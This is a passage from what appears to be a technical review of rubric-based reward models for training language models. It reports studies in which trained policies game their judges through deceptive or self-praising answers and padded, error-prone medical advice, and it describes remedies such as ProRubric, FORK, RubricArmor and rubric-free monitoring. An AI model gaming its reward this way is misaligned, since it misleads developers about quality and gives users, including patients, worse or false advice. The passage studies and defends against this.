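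He and colleagues avoided this by using o3-mini for their final scores instead of their own trained judge. By that measure, the policy met every criterion on 58.1% of AdvancedIF prompts, up from 51.4%.

A different judge can also be fooled, as GPT-4.1 was by the deceptive responses. In a milder example from CHERRL, a policy rewarded for self-praise on VerInstruct scored 23.7 on a test with programmatic checks, compared with 33.3 after clean training. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better response, it scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained policy scored 8.5.

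### Panels and human experts

A panel of judges from different companies should be harder to exploit than one judge, if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly credits 10% of the criteria that a response fails. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly credit only 0.1% of those criteria, but if they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure could be close to 10%.

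Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether different judges make the same errors. Three fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and two "decision models", which output a probability for each permitted answer and no text, judged about 5,000 pairs of responses and criteria that people had also labelled. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with people. On HelpSteer2, for example, agreement was 0.66 among one set of judges and 0.31 between those judges and the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one of the decision models was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent.

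People also disagree with one another, so some of the mismatch between the judges and the human labels reflects noise in the labels. But on essays by language learners, human raters agreed with each other much more (0.50) than the judges agreed with the labels (0.18).

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their own judges with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. They report macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on criteria that the experts passed and on those they failed, with 100 as a perfect score:

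| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| The three panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel's agreement with the experts is within the range found between human graders on similar benchmarks, so the panel is a reasonable reference. But requiring all three judges to agree made it no more accurate than its best member, as one would expect if their errors overlap. GPT-OSS-120B also matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so the reason to trust the panel more on that run is that it was independent of the training.

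Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as a lower bound, because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if all three judges reject it. This assumes that unanimous rejections are nearly always right. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models scored responses lower than people did on six of the seven graded datasets. If the three judges are also consistently too strict, some of the credit they count as exploitation could be legitimate. The large difference between the weak and strong training judges would remain, since the same three judges assessed both.

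The experts evaluated responses by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against any of these judges. It is unknown how well the panel agrees with experts about responses from late in a hacked run, where a reliable judge matters most. Goel and colleagues' expert comparison of research plans doesn't show this either, because it used a checkpoint from before the decline.

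## When a response meets the rubric but gets worse

A judge that never makes a mistake can still reward the wrong response, because it checks only what the rubric contains. Take two answers to the hypertension question. The short one has five sentences, all accurate. The padded one has twenty, including a history of the blood-pressure cuff and a claim that potassium-based salt substitutes are safe for everyone. That claim is false, and dangerous for people with kidney disease. A judge applies six equally weighted criteria correctly to both answers:

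| Criterion | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a specific change of diet | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends regular exercise | Yes | Yes |
| Advises a visit to a doctor | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to measure blood pressure at home | No | Yes |
| Mentions limiting alcohol | No | Yes |
| Does not tell the user to stop a prescribed drug | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | 0.67 | 1.00 |

GRPO will make the policy write more like the padded answer. Adding the criterion "makes no false claims" with the same weight wouldn't change this, since the padded answer would still score higher, 6/7 to 5/7. The new criterion would need more than twice the weight of each of the others to reverse the ranking.

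### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this failure in the medical policy they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training judges. Their panel of three frontier models compared its final responses with the original model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. Of the 432 prompts where both comparisons gave a clear winner, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the original without it on 304, and the reverse on only 8.

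In the rubric-free comparison, the judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the average ratings changed with training, on the study's own medical prompts and on HealthBench:

| Quality | Change, medical prompts | Change, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
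| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

A better training judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Mahmoud and colleagues told the rubric-free judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. The factual correctness scale also depends on the number of errors. If one claim in ten is false, a response with 10 claims has one error and scores about 5, while a response with 30 claims has three errors and scores about 3. The trained policy's responses were nearly three times as long as the original's, so some of the fall in correctness may come from making more claims rather than less reliable ones, though a patient gets more false advice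 in either case.

### Why rubrics reward additions

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubrics are much better at requiring content than at forbidding faults. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that ask for something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training affected them differently:

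| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of topics, lists or specific facts | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Presence of safety advice, such as seeing a doctor | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Presence of good style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Absence of false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
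| Absence of other unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the six or ten things that good advice on hypertension should contain, but can't list every way the advice could be false, misleading or irrelevant. Safety advice improved most, perhaps because a policy can add a stock sentence about seeing a doctor to almost any response.

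The evidence for this explanation is correlational. As a prompt's responses changed during training, meeting more presence criteria correlated with greater length (0.53) and more false claims (0.20), but not with a higher share of false claims (−0.01). Meeting more absence criteria did not correlate with length. Quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the cause by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each setting only once and used models to give the rubric-free verdicts.

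The rubrics came from RubricHub, whose pipeline uses reference responses, so this is not a direct test of rubrics written from the prompt alone. Rubrics written without a reference probably have the same weakness, since their generator has even less information about what could go wrong.

### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with two sizes of Qwen3 and three training runs for each. It measured quality with criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether a response gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating clearly that a patient needs emergency care. Training on a weighted sum of RubricHub's criteria raised the 4-billion-parameter model's ordinary HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the physicians' criteria from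 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", one of the trained models wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

This is stronger evidence than a rubric-free verdict alone because the physicians' criteria specify what a good response must do, though a language model still applied them. The training rubrics come from the same collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used, so the two studies don't show that every medical rubric has this effect.

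The study attributes the problem more to the weighted sum than to missing criteria, because a sum lets a policy make up for a wrong decision by adding easy details. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes the score.

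Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $q_i$ is 1 when the response complies with criterion $i$, and $\tilde{w}_k$ is the group's total weight, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

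The product is zero if the response fails any criterion in the group, so a response that meets four of five criteria gets no credit from that group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

ProRubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 32.1 to 35.0 and its score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the original model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Both results support the claim that the sum is part of the problem, but most of the loss remained. Shortening the trained answers by 42% hardly helped, so the answers must have had faults other than length.

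### Criteria against errors and padding

When a rubric is missing criteria, adding some that penalise faults may not help. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the "pitfall" criteria, which cover likely mistakes, left their policy's HealthBench score unchanged, even though o3-mini had written those criteria with the help of reference answers.

The experiment doesn't show that such criteria are useless, though. By Mahmoud and colleagues' count, about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics goes to presence criteria, so a policy that learned to avoid padding might gain little on that test. Comparing the two policies without a rubric would have been more informative. Some pitfalls also had the wrong sign, which may have weakened the result.

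A general instruction to the rubric generator doesn't solve the problem either. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models questions they couldn't answer from the supplied evidence. One asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials and gave no such probability. A generated rubric gave full credit for answering "0.0%" on prevention. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest answer explaining why no figure was possible scored 36.

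Rubrics from eleven generators rewarded unsupported answers at least as highly as honest ones on 8% to 26% of 150 such tasks. On 45 harder tasks, telling the generator to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's improvement was larger than chance would readily explain. These rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is unsupported. For one set of 45 attacks, three such models gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. Qin and colleagues showed that the weaknesses exist by attacking the rubrics with a strong model, but they did not train a policy on the rubrics to measure how often it would learn to exploit them.

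A reward can also penalise padding without listing every possible fault. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat the usual rubric score as *recall*, the share of the desired content that a response includes. Their method, FORK, adds *precision*, the share of the response that is both necessary and correct:

1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence.
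2. It decides which units help to meet each criterion. Each criterion has one point of credit, shared equally among those units, so four sentences that all recommend a doctor get a quarter of a point each.
3. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the model sets for the response.
4. The model checks separately whether each unit is factually correct.

The reward combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

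$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall. In the hypertension example, suppose all five sentences of the short answer are necessary and correct, but only eight of the padded answer's twenty are. With $\beta = 1$, the short answer has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and a reward of 0.80. The padded answer has a precision of 0.40, a recall of 1 and a reward of 0.57, so the short answer now wins.

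On RubricHub's medical prompts, a policy trained with the ordinary rubric reward won 10.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the original model. Training with FORK raised the win rate to 68.0%, with similar rubric coverage and responses 2.6 times shorter. On HealthBench, FORK raised it from 22.1% to 74.1%. GPT-5.4 judged these comparisons using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which penalise the same faults as FORK. Ryu and colleagues report that the FORK-trained policy still beat the original model under other instructions, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on the instructions used.

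FORK can penalize useful content because it uses the rubric to decide what is necessary. If the rubric doesn't mention painkillers, a warning that some of them raise blood pressure gets no credit and lowers the response's precision. Under an ordinary rubric, the warning wouldn't affect the score. FORK is therefore safer when the rubric covers most of what a good response should contain.

### Attacking the rubric before training

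Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions by having a model try to exploit each rubric before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, begins with a rubric written from the prompt:

1. An attacker writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge checks that the response gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
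3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The judge scores the response again. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the response loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.
5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row bring no accepted change.

For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might only require the response to name Paris. The attacker could answer that Paris is the capital of France, a country in Asia. The repaired rubric would also require the geography to be correct. This works for mistakes the attacker thinks of, but nobody can add a criterion for every false statement about France.

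Across nine sets of response pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and on one set of difficult chat comparisons it fell below that of the original rubrics. Accuracy was 72.8% when the model wrote a response without trying to include a defect. This fits the pitfall result, since a model seems to find useful faults more reliably when it has to demonstrate them.

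Yang and colleagues also trained three policies on 2,000 ordinary user prompts. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted to reduce the advantage of longer responses:

| Policy | Original | Rubrics from the prompt | Chasing the Tail | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

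RubricArmor's gains over Chasing the Tail, another method for refining rubrics, are small but consistent. The comparison adjusts for length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain them. But the benchmark doesn't measure factual correctness separately, and the training judge and evaluator were both versions of GPT-4.1. RubricArmor needs no reference answers or human preferences, though it calls stronger models several times for each rubric.

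### Telling excellent responses from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, focus on errors among the highest-scoring responses. Training makes those responses more common, so a mistake in ranking them matters more than a mistake among poor ones. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original policy $\pi_0$, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

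Suppose the original policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, about 63% of responses come from the original policy's top tenth by reward, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. So if the rubric gives its highest scores to padded answers, most of the trained policy's responses will be padded. Confusing two kinds of bad answer that both score low has little effect, because the trained policy rarely writes either kind.

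A rubric that any decent response can satisfy is therefore a poor guide late in training. Zhang and colleagues start with responses from strong models, score them with the current rubric and take the top two. GPT-4.1 then compares the two and adds or refines criteria to reflect their differences. In one medical example, two responses had tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for mentioning urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

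They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts with different rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared the results with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

| Responses used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
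| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In longer runs, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Even these rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 47.9% of high-quality pairs, counting ties as errors, compared with 40.3% for the original rubrics. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so some of the improvement may reflect its preferences.

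A rubric that distinguishes better between responses may still have too many criteria for what to include and too few for what to leave out. The most common refinement, at 16.7% of changes, was to require an explicit statement or justification, while only 6.6% of changes added penalties or prohibitions. Strong responses may differ mainly in what they include, so comparing them would add more requirements to include things. The method is promising for recognising expert detail, but less so for stopping a policy from surrounding that detail with padding.

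### Comparing responses without the rubric during training

Rubric scores can't reveal a fault that the rubric omits, even if a perfect judge assigns them. Neither updating criteria during training nor Rubric Dropout guarantees that a missing criterion will appear. A developer can look for the problem with a regular comparison that ignores the rubric:

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts and save the original model's responses.
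2. At regular intervals, have the current policy answer the same prompts.
3. Show each pair to independent judges in both orders, without the rubric. Ask which response is better overall, and which is more accurate, relevant and concise.
4. Plot the policy's win rates alongside its rubric score.

If the rubric score rises while the overall win rate falls, the policy is probably learning to satisfy the rubric in ways that make its responses worse. In Ryu and colleagues' run with the ordinary reward, rubric coverage soon levelled off, but the win rate against the original model kept falling. Asking about each quality separately helps to show why. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the trained policy kept winning on completeness, but its win rates on correctness, relevance, conciseness and safety fell below 50%.

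The check takes little compute. With 300 prompts and both orders, each judge makes 600 comparisons, whereas training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* generated 512 responses for scoring at every step.

But one judge isn't enough. In that study's science runs, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model in 90.3% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%. In writing, both strongly preferred the trained policy, so the reversal in medicine doesn't extend to every kind of task. A general comparison can also miss damage in a particular field. In the CHERRL experiments by Wang and colleagues, the policy rewarded for warm phrases did worse on HealthBench than the cleanly trained one, but on Arena-Hard, which uses general prompts, the two scored 10.7 and 10.6.

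The comparison should therefore use prompts from the field the policy is being trained in. When independent judges disagree as sharply as they did in science, a developer needs experts to read a sample of the responses. Training can still be label-free, because the experts don't have to label the training prompts.
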